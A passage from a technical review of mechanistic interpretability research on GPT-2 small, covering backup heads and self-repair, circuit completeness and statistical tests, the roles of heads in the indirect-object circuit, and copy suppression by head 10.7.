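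Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent self-repair is of this kind. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons that carried about half the effect on the answer. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of this signal, rather than deleting it, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (its value for the opposite answer). At each strength, they measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right answer.

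A backup that switches on when the signal fails would contribute a steady amount and then jump. A unit that always opposes the signal would change in a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

$\gamma$ is negative for a unit that opposes the signal. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others, with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range. Those two strengths lay between the fitted ones, so the result shows that the response is smooth but does not prove that it is exactly linear. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

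Rescaling also accounted for a much smaller share here than Rushing and Nanda estimated, at most 4.5%. Gong and colleagues likewise found that the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the scale could not change. Rescaling seems to matter a lot for some heads and very little for others.

These accounts differ on whether a circuit should include backup heads. If a backup head is dormant until the model is damaged, a circuit without it can correctly list what the model uses on normal inputs and still fail the completeness test, which compares behaviour under damage. If the head already influences the answer before any damage, omitting it also misdescribes the undamaged model. The eight backup heads contributed 0.57 before Gong and colleagues removed anything, so as a group they were not dormant.

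Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair does limited harm to circuit discovery, because researchers only need to decide whether a component matters, and important components usually matter so much that incomplete repair cannot hide them. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring individual components in the intact model cannot distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

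Their remedy is to measure each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing a chosen set of heads, then rank heads by how much their effect grows. When the chosen set is the Name Mover Heads, this method ranks a random backup head above a random non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method they tested that uses only the intact model and 50% for guessing. Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. This score covers only one choice of $K$, the Name Mover Heads, and not the subsets that the greedy search found.

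The evidence from other models is weaker. In eight of them, the heads that the method added to circuits for repeated text always did better than random heads, but they outperformed the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

An OR is only one way for two components to combine. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe circuits as built from three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs and an OR gate needs only one, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example. An ADDER gate sums the separate contributions of its inputs.

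They illustrate this with a tiny transformer in which two heads feed a function $m$ of their sum $x$. Each head outputs 1, except that the second outputs 1.5 in the ADDER. With $\text{ReLU}(z)$ equal to $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, the three functions are

$$m_{\text{AND}}=\text{ReLU}(x-1),\qquad m_{\text{OR}}=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x),\qquad m_{\text{ADDER}}=\text{ReLU}(x)$$

| Gate | Output with both heads | With one head | With neither | Removing one head from the working model (noising) | Restoring one head to the corrupted model (denoising) |
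|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Output falls | No change |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | No change | Output rises |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | Output falls | Output rises |

Noising therefore finds every input to AND and ADDER gates, and denoising finds every input to OR and ADDER gates. Most circuit-discovery programs use only noising, so they miss OR branches, though not all programs miss them in the same way.

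At the OR gate, ACDC removes the first head, measures no change and discards it. Removing the second head then breaks the behaviour, so ACDC keeps that one. Which head it keeps depends on the order in which it tests them.

Edge attribution patching finds neither branch, because it relies on the gradient and the OR function is flat at $x=2$. Methods that learn which connections to delete usually keep one branch, because the second adds nothing to faithfulness and their training objective favors small circuits. Which branch they keep depends on the starting values.

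A faithful circuit can be incomplete because the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate.

Chen and colleagues changed three discovery methods so that each used noising and denoising together, and applied them to three tasks in GPT-2 small. To compare the circuits, they measured completeness differently from Wang and colleagues. They removed the entire circuit from the model and measured how far the remainder's output moved from the original, which requires no search through subsets. In the OR example, the model still works after $C_1$ alone is removed, so we know that the circuit is missing something.

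By this measure, the combined circuits were more complete than noising circuits of the same size, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections. The difference was largest for edge attribution patching. The combined circuits also varied less when the researchers repeated the search with different random seeds. Faithfulness was about the same overall, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show a direct advantage over existing circuits.

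Comparing the two searches also roughly sorts the connections. Those that appear only in the noising search should be AND inputs, those only in the denoising search OR inputs, and those in both ADDER inputs. On the indirect-object task, the OR inputs to a component came almost entirely from heads of the same class, as one would expect of backups, while the AND inputs usually came from different classes.

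The sorting relies on both searches returning about the same number of connections. If noising returns more, the sorting mislabels some ADDER inputs as AND. Real components also write vectors that vary continuously, so many of them may fall between the three types.

The new measure of completeness also has a weakness. A circuit needs to include only one input to each AND gate, because removing that input disables the gate. More generally, a circuit can score well by including any component the model cannot work without. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out the first MLP layer alone reverses the sign of the logit difference, so a circuit consisting of only that layer would easily pass this test while explaining almost nothing about how the model picks a name.

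### Statistical tests

None of these scores comes with a rule for how small it must be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues replaced them with statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) and applied the tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic, built into transformers by compiling a program, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had discovered the other four, including the indirect-object circuit, in trained models.

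Their three strictest tests correspond loosely to the original criteria:

- *Equivalence.* On a random input, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit's chance to lie anywhere between 40% and 60%.
- *Independence.* After the removal of the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the score of the full model. Any relation means that some information relevant to the task survives outside the circuit.
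- *Minimality.* Removing a connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those. A real connection had to have the larger effect in more than 90% of comparisons.

The synthetic circuits passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. The indirect-object circuit and a GPT-2 small circuit for completing a year with a later one failed all three. Two other circuits came from very small transformers. One, for continuing repeated text, passed the independence and minimality tests, and the other, for completing Python documentation, passed the minimality test.

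A circuit that fails such tests can still have value. Equivalence is especially strict because it depends only on how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail the equivalence test completely, even though it would be almost perfectly faithful by the original formula. When Shi and colleagues instead compared the indirect-object circuit with random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, it was significantly more faithful.

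The minimality result seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that every head in the circuit was needed. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect on faithfulness. But the two tests treat redundancy in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues looked for a situation in which each head matters, after removing others if necessary. Shi and colleagues removed each connection while the rest of the circuit was in place. In the OR example, with both sub-circuits included, every component passes the first test and fails the second. A circuit that includes backup heads for the sake of completeness is therefore likely to look wasteful under the stricter test. (The two groups also counted different things, heads in one case and connections in the other.)

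When Shi and colleagues knocked out components by replacing their activations with ones from a similar sentence, knocking out the entire model did less damage on the indirect-object task than knocking out only the circuit. This didn't happen when they replaced the activations with zeros. More damage after removal therefore doesn't always mean that a circuit is more complete, which is a problem for the measure that Chen and colleagues use.

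Passing is also weaker evidence than it sounds. All three strict tests assume that the circuit is good, and it passes unless the data refute this. A poor circuit would therefore pass if there were too little data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

### No description required

A circuit can meet all three of the original criteria even if no one has explained what any of its components computes. The formulas use only a set of components, its subsets and a score on the task, so Wang and colleagues would have got the same scores if they had accidentally swapped the descriptions of two classes of heads.

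In the indirect-object circuit, four heads called the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name. Their minimality scores run from 0.19 to 0.77, well above those of the circuit's weakest heads, which is good evidence that they belong. Yet Wang and colleagues list the attention patterns of these heads among the things they do not understand.

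## What is known about each head in the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit into seven classes and gave each class a short description. Together, the descriptions form a three-step procedure: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that appears twice, and output the name that is left. Tests on random text or calculations from the weights support some of the descriptions, while others rest mainly on patching and attention patterns in sentences from the 15 templates.

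The table uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three heads are marked "fuzzy", the researchers' word for heads that resemble their class but also attend to other tokens. The last column lists the gaps in the original 2022 study, some of which later work has narrowed.

| Class | Where it attends | Claimed output | Evidence | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
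| Duplicate Token Heads (0.1, 3.0, fuzzy 0.10) | From the second "John" to the first | The position of the first "John" | Patching; 0.1 and 3.0 also attend to earlier copies of random tokens | Whether the weights match identical tokens and copy positions |
| Previous Token Heads (2.2, 4.11) | From each token to the one before it, such as from "went" to "John" | Which token came before | Patching; highest scores of all heads on random tokens | Whether the weights pass this to the Induction Heads' keys |
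| Induction Heads (5.5, 6.9, fuzzy 5.8 and 5.9) | From the second "John" to "went" | That "John" is a repeat, and where it first appeared | Patching; 5.5 and 6.9 also continue repeated random text | How they produce the position signal |
| S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | From the final "to" to the second "John" (0.51 on average) | A position signal and a token signal that steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John" | Patching with each signal altered separately | Why they attend to the second "John" |
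| Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | From the final "to" to "Mary" (0.59 on average) | The name they attend to | Patching; copy scores above 95% | What their keys contribute |
| Negative Name Mover Heads (10.7, 11.10) | From the final "to" to earlier names | The opposite of the name they attend to | Patching; 98% on the reversed copy score | Why the model has them |
| Backup Name Mover Heads (9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9) | Varies | Varies | Larger effect on the answer once the Name Mover Heads are gone | Most of their individual behaviour |

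### Copying names and suppressing them

The evidence for the Name Mover Heads is some of the best, because Wang and colleagues tested what these heads write separately from where they attend. They took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by a head's OV circuit and then by the unembedding matrix, which simulates a head that attends only to that name. The same name was among the five highest logits in more than 95% of 1,000 samples for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. On the task itself, a head that attended more to a name also wrote more in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81.

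The copy score measures only whether the right name ranks in the top five, so a head that barely raised that name's logit could still score highly. The calculation also starts from a vector near the bottom of the network, whereas the real heads read vectors that eight or nine more layers have added to.

For the two Negative Name Mover Heads, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV circuit and repeated the calculation. The score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head, so these heads make the model less likely to predict the names they attend to. They speculated that this hedges the model's predictions and reduces the penalty for confident mistakes during training, but did not test this. Later work describes one of the two heads, 10.7, in far more detail and on ordinary web text.

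None of this explains why the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Wang and colleagues reasoned that the keys at "Mary" probably contain little information about the task, because the name comes so early in the sentence. They therefore looked for the answer in the queries.

### The position and token signals

The researchers found the four S-Inhibition Heads by path patching into those queries. When they patched all four at once, the Name Mover Heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

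The S-Inhibition Heads carry two signals. The token signal identifies the repeated name, so that the Name Mover Heads avoid "John" wherever it occurs. The position signal identifies the place of its first mention, so that they avoid that place whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues separated the two by copying in the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. The average logit differences were:

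| Token signal | Correct position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

They summarised these results in a formula:

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for a correct position signal and −1 for a reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for a correct token signal, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for a reversed one. The formula's mean error is about 7% of the normal logit difference. All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, so adding a constant of about 0.28 would cut the error to roughly 3%.

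This formula is one of the few descriptions of heads in the circuit that predict an amount. But it covers four heads together and predicts only the model's final preference, not each head's share or the vectors the heads write.

Wang and colleagues did not know exactly what the position signal represents, but they expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of "John". Their evidence was that the logit difference barely changed (3.57 instead of 3.56) with a longer opening, which moves both mentions but keeps the distance between them. This rules out absolute position but does not test whether the signal represents distance.

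Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a different conclusion. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In layer 5, three of these directions clearly mattered for the model's answer. All three responded to a repeated name that had earlier stood next to "and", so the researchers guessed that the signal records whether the name first came before or after "and".

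They tested this without the autoencoder by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from another sentence. That sentence had different names, a longer opening and extra text between the two mentions, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". About 93% of the logit difference survived, measured against deleting those outputs. When the other sentence differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", 43% survived. The distance hypothesis is therefore wrong, at least as the main explanation. The 43% that survived suggests that part of the signal doesn't depend on the word "and".

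### Where the signals come from

The S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John" but pass on information about the first, so some earlier head must have brought that information forward. Wang and colleagues traced it to Duplicate Token Heads 0.1 and 3.0 and Induction Heads 5.5 and 6.9. When they altered the position signal in these heads' outputs, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that fall. The token signal must therefore come mostly from elsewhere, presumably the second "John" itself.

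The researchers also tested the heads on sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy, and both raised the logit of the token that came next. The two Previous Token Heads ranked first and second for attention to the preceding token. Random text contains no names or grammar, so these attention patterns are not specific to the indirect-object templates.

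The test provides less evidence about what the heads write. On repeated text, an induction head raises the logit of the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. After the second "John", that would be "went". In the indirect-object circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads use the induction heads' output to locate a name. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how one of these effects produces the other. They also lacked time to check the heads' weights. The checks would show whether the Duplicate Token Heads' QK circuit matches identical tokens and whether their OV circuit copies information about position. For the Induction Heads, the checks would confirm the copying and the connection to the Previous Token Heads.

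*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) provides part of this account. It splits the weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. One piece of head 3.0 responds to repeated names, and one piece of head 5.5 is related to induction. Both are among the strongest inputs to two pieces of S-Inhibition Head 8.6 that help determine what the head copies.

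Removing one query piece and one key piece from the weights of head 8.6 greatly reduced its attention to the second "John". The key piece takes input from the same pieces of 3.0 and 5.5, so the head seems to attend to the second "John" partly because earlier heads have marked it as a repeat.

This covers only one of the four S-Inhibition Heads, and Cao and colleagues write that several similar pieces are still only partly understood. It also does not fit well with the original patching results. When Wang and colleagues patched the keys of all four S-Inhibition Heads, heads 0.1 and 3.0 had the opposite effect to the one they had through the values. The three fuzzy heads were the ones that helped through the keys. Head 8.6 may differ from the other three S-Inhibition Heads, but nobody has shown that it does.

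The fuzzy heads show the behavior of their classes only weakly. Head 5.8 gives "went" less than a tenth of its attention, and 5.9 also attends to tokens before the name. Head 0.10 did not stand out in tests on repeated random tokens. On web text it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name it attends to the earlier mention, so it may detect repeated names rather than repeated tokens in general.

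The descriptions also leave out the MLPs and layer normalisation, which Wang and colleagues say they do not understand. Their path patching recomputes the MLPs along each route, so an effect they attribute to a head includes the effect of any MLPs that process its output.

### Eight backup heads with at least four behaviours

The Backup Name Mover Heads belong together because their effect on the answer was large enough after the Name Mover Heads were gone. Wang and colleagues then looked at what each one does in the undamaged model:

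- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like Name Mover Heads.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both.
- Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mainly copies that, which favours the wrong answer.
- Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". Wang and colleagues describe it in one place as copying that name and in another as writing against it.

They did not investigate these differences thoroughly, and they note that which backup heads are included makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. The class name is accurate for about half of its members, and even those heads may do something unrelated on other text. Kissane and colleagues found that removing head 10.2 did more damage than removing any other head in its layer on two very different tasks, copying digits from earlier in a text and completing web addresses.

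### Sentences in which both names repeat

Wang and colleagues tested the three-step procedure on sentences outside the templates. If both names appear twice, the second step discards both and leaves no name to output. To create this case, they inserted a short sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the errors come from repeating "Mary" rather than from adding a sentence.

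This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting repeats. But the model still preferred the right name about 77% of the time, and the procedure doesn't explain why. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-Inhibition Heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but did not pursue this further.

Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the whole model and the circuit on sentences of this kind. They measured these logit differences:

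| Sentences | Whole model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 |

On the last set, the circuit's logit difference is 2.6 times the model's, which is an artefact of the ablation. Wang and colleagues defined the circuit by head and position, so the heads that detect repeats work normally at the second "John" but are replaced by their averages at the second "Mary". The circuit therefore never receives the information that "Mary" repeats too, while in the whole model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues call the circuit's advantage "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject.

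When they looked for the circuits the model uses on the new sentences, they found all 26 heads again, plus ten extra connections for one variant and twenty for the other. The list of heads therefore generalised better than the procedure proposed to explain what the heads do.

The study also found that the label "previous-token head" does not fully describe heads 2.2 and 4.11. From the token just after the first "John", they attend to "John" more than they attend to "Mary" from the token just after the first "Mary". A head that only attended to the preceding token would treat the two names alike. Head 4.11 otherwise behaves almost identically in the circuit and in the whole model, and head 2.2 differs very little between them.

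Small changes to the templates can expose behaviour that the circuit was not meant to explain. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, varied the object being given. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of the prompts about "the keys" and on 7.5% of the others. The circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but they counted any first word other than the right name as a failure. The model therefore did not necessarily prefer the wrong name, and may have produced neither name in these cases.

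### The same labels in other models and tasks

Researchers have applied the same labels to heads in other models, often with less testing. One study of the indirect-object task in Pythia-160M, a language model similar in size to GPT-2 small, called head 2.6 a previous-token head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, rechecked this label after an automated agent's experiments failed to support it. On 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label is therefore inaccurate as a general description of the head's attention, although the head may still attend to the previous token where the task needs it.

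Haklay and colleagues found similar problems in a circuit for entity tracking in LLaMA-7B. The prompts list which object is in which box and then ask about one box, as in "Box C contains the". The original study labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning that they attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Individual heads attended most to the correct object in 2% to 90% of examples, and only 12 did so in more than half. For five heads, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first in more than half of the examples. A group of such heads could still retrieve the right object on average, but the description does not fit most of them individually.

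Another Pythia-160M head, 9.5, has conflicting labels. *Talking Heads* (2024) calls it a mover head that receives its signal from inhibition head 6.6, mostly through a single part of the weights, as in GPT-2. The earlier study of the same model and task calls it a copy-suppression head that lowers the correct name's logit. The two labels imply opposite signs for the head's output, unless "mover" includes heads that write negatively.

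Conversely, different labels can describe the same behaviour. Haklay and colleagues list the roles that circuit studies have given to heads in GPT-2 small. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", heads 5.5 and 6.9 are called "year identification" heads because they attend to "32". An induction head would also attend to "32", because that token followed "17" the first time it appeared. In acronym completion, Name Mover Head 9.9 is called a "letter mover" that copies capital letters. It copies the tokens it attends to in both this task and indirect-object identification, although the tokens differ.

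Inhibition heads transfer less readily to other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) studied GPT-2 Medium on questions about the colours of listed objects. The model's inhibition heads do not consistently attend to the right colours on this task. The researchers suspect that information about which object the question concerns arrives only after these heads have run. That is a guess, and it does not explain what makes inhibition heads attend where they do.

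### Functions, roles and names

No class of heads has a function for both where it attends and what it writes, if a function means a rule that holds beyond the original task. For the Previous Token Heads and heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9, the attention function is reasonably well supported, since their patterns also appear on random tokens, but what they write is known mainly through its effect on this circuit. The OV circuits of the Name Mover Heads copy names in general, and those of the Negative Name Mover Heads suppress them, but the explanation of where these heads attend comes from indirect-object sentences.

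Only the role of the S-Inhibition Heads is known. It has been measured more carefully than any other role in the circuit, including the relative strength of its two signals, and Cao and colleagues have begun to explain the attention of one head. For the three fuzzy heads, even the role is uncertain, because their effect through the S-Inhibition Heads' keys is measurable but its purpose is a hypothesis.

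The label "Backup Name Mover Head" groups eight heads by what happens after the circuit is damaged, although the heads do different things. Some copy the right name, some copy both names, and one mainly copies the wrong name. The Name Mover Heads' description could apply to four of the eight if they passed the same copying test. The other four need separate descriptions.

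## One head explained over a whole training distribution

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small lowers the logit of the correct name on indirect-object sentences. *Copy Suppression* examines the same head, labeled L10H7 in the paper, on ordinary web text. It concludes that most of the head's effect is to make a word less likely when the model is about to predict that word and the word already appears in the text.

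They tested this on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data, rather than on sentences written for one task. When they released the study in 2023, they believed it was the most comprehensive description of any component of a language model.

### Copy suppression in three steps

The researchers' main example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", because it has just appeared.
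2. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other words, including "war".

If one removes the head, the model completes the phrase as "love and love".

To see how common this is, the researchers mean-ablated the head and recorded how much the model's loss rose at each position. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token.) The 5% of positions where the head had the most effect account for half of its total benefit, so they sampled from those. They counted a case as copy suppression if a token from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before the head, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. All three conditions held in 80% of the sampled cases.

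| Text so far | Token the head attends to | Prediction it suppresses | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" | "Adobe" | "Adobe" | "passwords" |
| "tourist area in Beijing. A university in" | "Beijing" | "Beijing" | "Northeastern" |
| "America's private prisons … the biggest private" | "prisons" | "prison" | "-" |

The sample contains only positions where the head helps a great deal, so the 80% says little about what it does elsewhere.

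### Evidence from the weights

The researchers next asked what the head would write if it attended to a single token and nothing else. They multiplied out its OV circuit for the whole vocabulary:

$$W_U\,W_O W_V\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

$W_E$ is the matrix of token embeddings, the vectors the model starts with. The researchers passed these through the first MLP layer because GPT-2 small seems to use that layer's output to identify tokens. When they deleted the original embedding just after this layer, the model's loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

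Each column of the resulting table lists how attending to one token changes every logit, and the diagonal entry is the token's effect on its own logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative of the 50,257 entries in its column. A randomly chosen entry would be that low about 0.02% of the time. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "the". The researchers suggest that one occurrence of "the" is weak evidence that it will appear again, so there is little copying to suppress.

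Real text gave similar results. Among pairs of positions where the head gave the source more than 10% of its attention, the source token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. In 42% of pairs it was in the top ten but not first, and in 90% of those the most suppressed token was a closely related one, such as a plural, a capitalised form or another form of the same verb. It is therefore more accurate to say that the head suppresses a word and its variants. These variants have similar vectors, but the researchers found that the similarity was too weak to explain the whole effect.

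The QK circuit needs a different table, because the hypothesis is that the head looks for tokens the model is *predicting*. The query should therefore be the direction that raises a token's logit, which is its row in the unembedding matrix:

$$W_U\,W_Q^\top W_K\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Each row now stands for a predicted token and each column for a token in the text. In 95.72% of rows, the diagonal entry is the largest, so a prediction of "love" draws more attention to "love" than to any other token in the vocabulary.

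GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head might produce this result simply by matching identical tokens, as a Duplicate Token Head does. To test this, the researchers replaced the predicted token's direction with the first MLP layer's output for that token, and the match became much weaker. Duplicate Token Head 3.0 shows the opposite pattern. Its typical diagonal entry ranks second in its row when the query represents a token in the text, but around 1,900th when the query represents a prediction.

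Both tables concern idealised inputs and report ranks, so they show which token the head would attend to or suppress most, but not by how much.

### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

The researchers then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained. The head's normal output at a destination position $D$ is the sum of $A_{DS}\,v_S$ over source positions $S$, where $A_{DS}$ is the head's attention from $D$ to $S$ and $v_S$ is the vector that its OV circuit produces from $S$. The copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) restricts this sum in two ways.

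The QK restriction keeps only the 5% of source tokens that the logit lens ranks as the most likely next tokens at $D$. With 400 tokens of earlier text, it keeps 20. It replaces the vectors from all other sources with averages.

The OV restriction reduces each remaining vector to its component along the unembedding direction $\hat u_S$ of the source token, and keeps that component only if it is negative:

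$$A_{DS}\,\min(0,\;v_S\cdot\hat u_S)\,\hat u_S$$

In the running example, the head can now do only one thing with "love", which is to lower the logit of "love".

The score compares the damage from this ablation with the damage from removing the head's direct contribution to the logits. $\bar D_{\text{CSPA}}$ is the average KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions under CSPA, and $\bar D_{\text{MA}}$ is the same average under mean ablation:

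$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{\bar D_{\text{CSPA}}}{\bar D_{\text{MA}}}$$

The score is 100% if the restricted head leaves the predictions unchanged and 0% if it is no better than a constant.

CSPA explains 76.9% of the head's effect. It explains 81.1% with only the OV restriction and 95.2% with only the QK restriction. These separate losses of 18.9 and 4.8 points add up to close to the combined loss of 23.1, so about four fifths of what CSPA misses is in what the head writes. Word variants probably account for some of this. A vector that suppresses "prison" lies only partly along the direction for "prisons", and the OV restriction discards the rest.

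The description works best at the positions where the head affects the predictions most. The researchers divided the positions into 100 equal groups by how much mean ablation changed the predictions, and CSPA explained 88.1% in the group with the largest changes.

### What 76.9% measures

The 76.9% figure is a ratio of two averages, and a few positions with large effects can dominate both. It therefore doesn't mean that the rule predicts the head's output correctly 76.9% of the time. Suppose removing a head changes the predictions by 0.001 at 99 positions and by 0.2 at one. A description that was perfect at that one position and useless at the other 99 would still score 67%.

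Other metrics give different results. CSPA explained 82% when the researchers replaced KL divergence with the average change in loss, but only 45% when they used the *absolute* change, which keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out. The restricted head is therefore about as useful to the model as the real one on average, but its effects on individual tokens often differ. Even in the 1% of cases where the head changes the loss most, CSPA explained 73.3% by the absolute measure.

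Part of the reason is that head 10.7 worsens the prediction almost as often as it improves it. Most heads in the last three layers also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. CSPA reproduces the large, helpful suppressions well but reproduces the many small effects, whether helpful or harmful, poorly.

In a post about the project, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, three of the study's authors, note that KL divergence can also miss some effects because it gives most weight to tokens that already have a high probability. If the head lowers the probability of the correct token from one in a million to one in two million, the loss rises noticeably but the KL divergence hardly changes. CSPA is likely to miss such cases too, because it keeps only sources to which the model already assigns a high probability.

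The figure covers only the direct path from the head to the logits. This is reasonable for this head because removing the direct path raised the average loss by 0.0102, while removing all the indirect paths through later components raised it by 0.0016. But a full account would have to include both.

The zero point is also rather generous. When the researchers applied the same ablation to the other heads in the last three layers, it explained more than 50% of the effect for many of them, although most of those heads do not suppress copying. Head 10.7 had the highest score, so the result does distinguish it. But a score of 50% is not evidence that copy suppression is half of what a head does, and comparing 76.9% with these other scores is more informative than comparing it with zero.

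McDougall and colleagues report that they developed the ablation by looking for cases that were clearly copy suppression but that the current version missed, adjusting the method, and repeating this until it captured everything that looked like copy suppression. This is a good way to discover a rule, and it led them to the suppression of word variants. However, the final score does not test a hypothesis they had fixed in advance.

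### Attention taken from the head itself

CSPA cannot replace head 10.7, because calculating it requires running the head. Both the attention weight $A_{DS}$ and the strength of the suppression, $v_S\cdot\hat u_S$, come from the real head. The description determines only which sources count and in which direction the head may write. *Copy Suppression* acknowledges that it does not explain precisely when or how much the head suppresses copying in different contexts.

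The researchers did try to derive the attention from a rule. If the head attends to "love" because the model is predicting "love", then the part of the residual stream along the unembedding direction of "love" should be enough to calculate the attention score. They recalculated every score from that part alone and left the OV circuit untouched. This version explained only 25% of the head's effect.

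They then included the directions of related words, so that a prediction of "prison" could draw attention to "prisons", and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. These changes raised the score to 61%. But fitting two numbers for each of 50,257 tokens adds about 100,000 numbers, roughly half as many as the head has weights, so much of the improvement came from fitting rather than from a short description.

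The remaining failures still looked like copy suppression. Only 57 of 6,000 cases had a KL divergence above 0.1, and in 39 of those the head was attending most to a capitalised word. The researchers think the head follows the same rule in these cases but detects the prediction through a signal they have not identified.

Other experiments also suggest a missing signal. At the positions where the head helps most, the researchers selected the tokens it attended to most, which received 21% of its attention on average. When they kept only the part of each key that identifies the token, the median change in attention was a fall of 9 percentage points. The fall was 6 points when they used a representation that also included what the earlier layers compute from the token alone. Keeping only the part of the query in the predicted token's direction also caused large falls. The rest of the query, which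 is perpendicular to that direction, therefore affects the attention, and the researchers say they are not sure what it represents.

The unidentified part does not seem to carry a wholly separate behaviour, because it tends to matter most in the same cases as the predicted token's direction. Its source is partly known, since Name Mover Heads 9.6 and 9.9 write both parts on the indirect-object task. On that task, the unidentified part contributes slightly more than the predicted token's direction to head 10.7's preference for the right name.

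McDougall and colleagues call the query input the main limitation of the project. For a long time they were convinced that this input was the predicted token's direction, because every experiment they had run agreed with that. The 95.72% figure in the QK circuit table was consistent with this mistaken view. The table shows that the direction can attract the head's attention, whereas the projection experiment tested whether the head relies on that direction in real text.

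### Self-repair by two negative heads

Copy suppression explains part of the self-repair in the indirect-object circuit. Normally, the Name Mover Heads predict "Mary", and heads 10.7 and 11.10 respond by attending to "Mary" and lowering its logit. If a researcher removes the Name Mover Heads, these two negative heads have much less to suppress, so they lower the logit by less, which offsets part of the drop caused by the removal.

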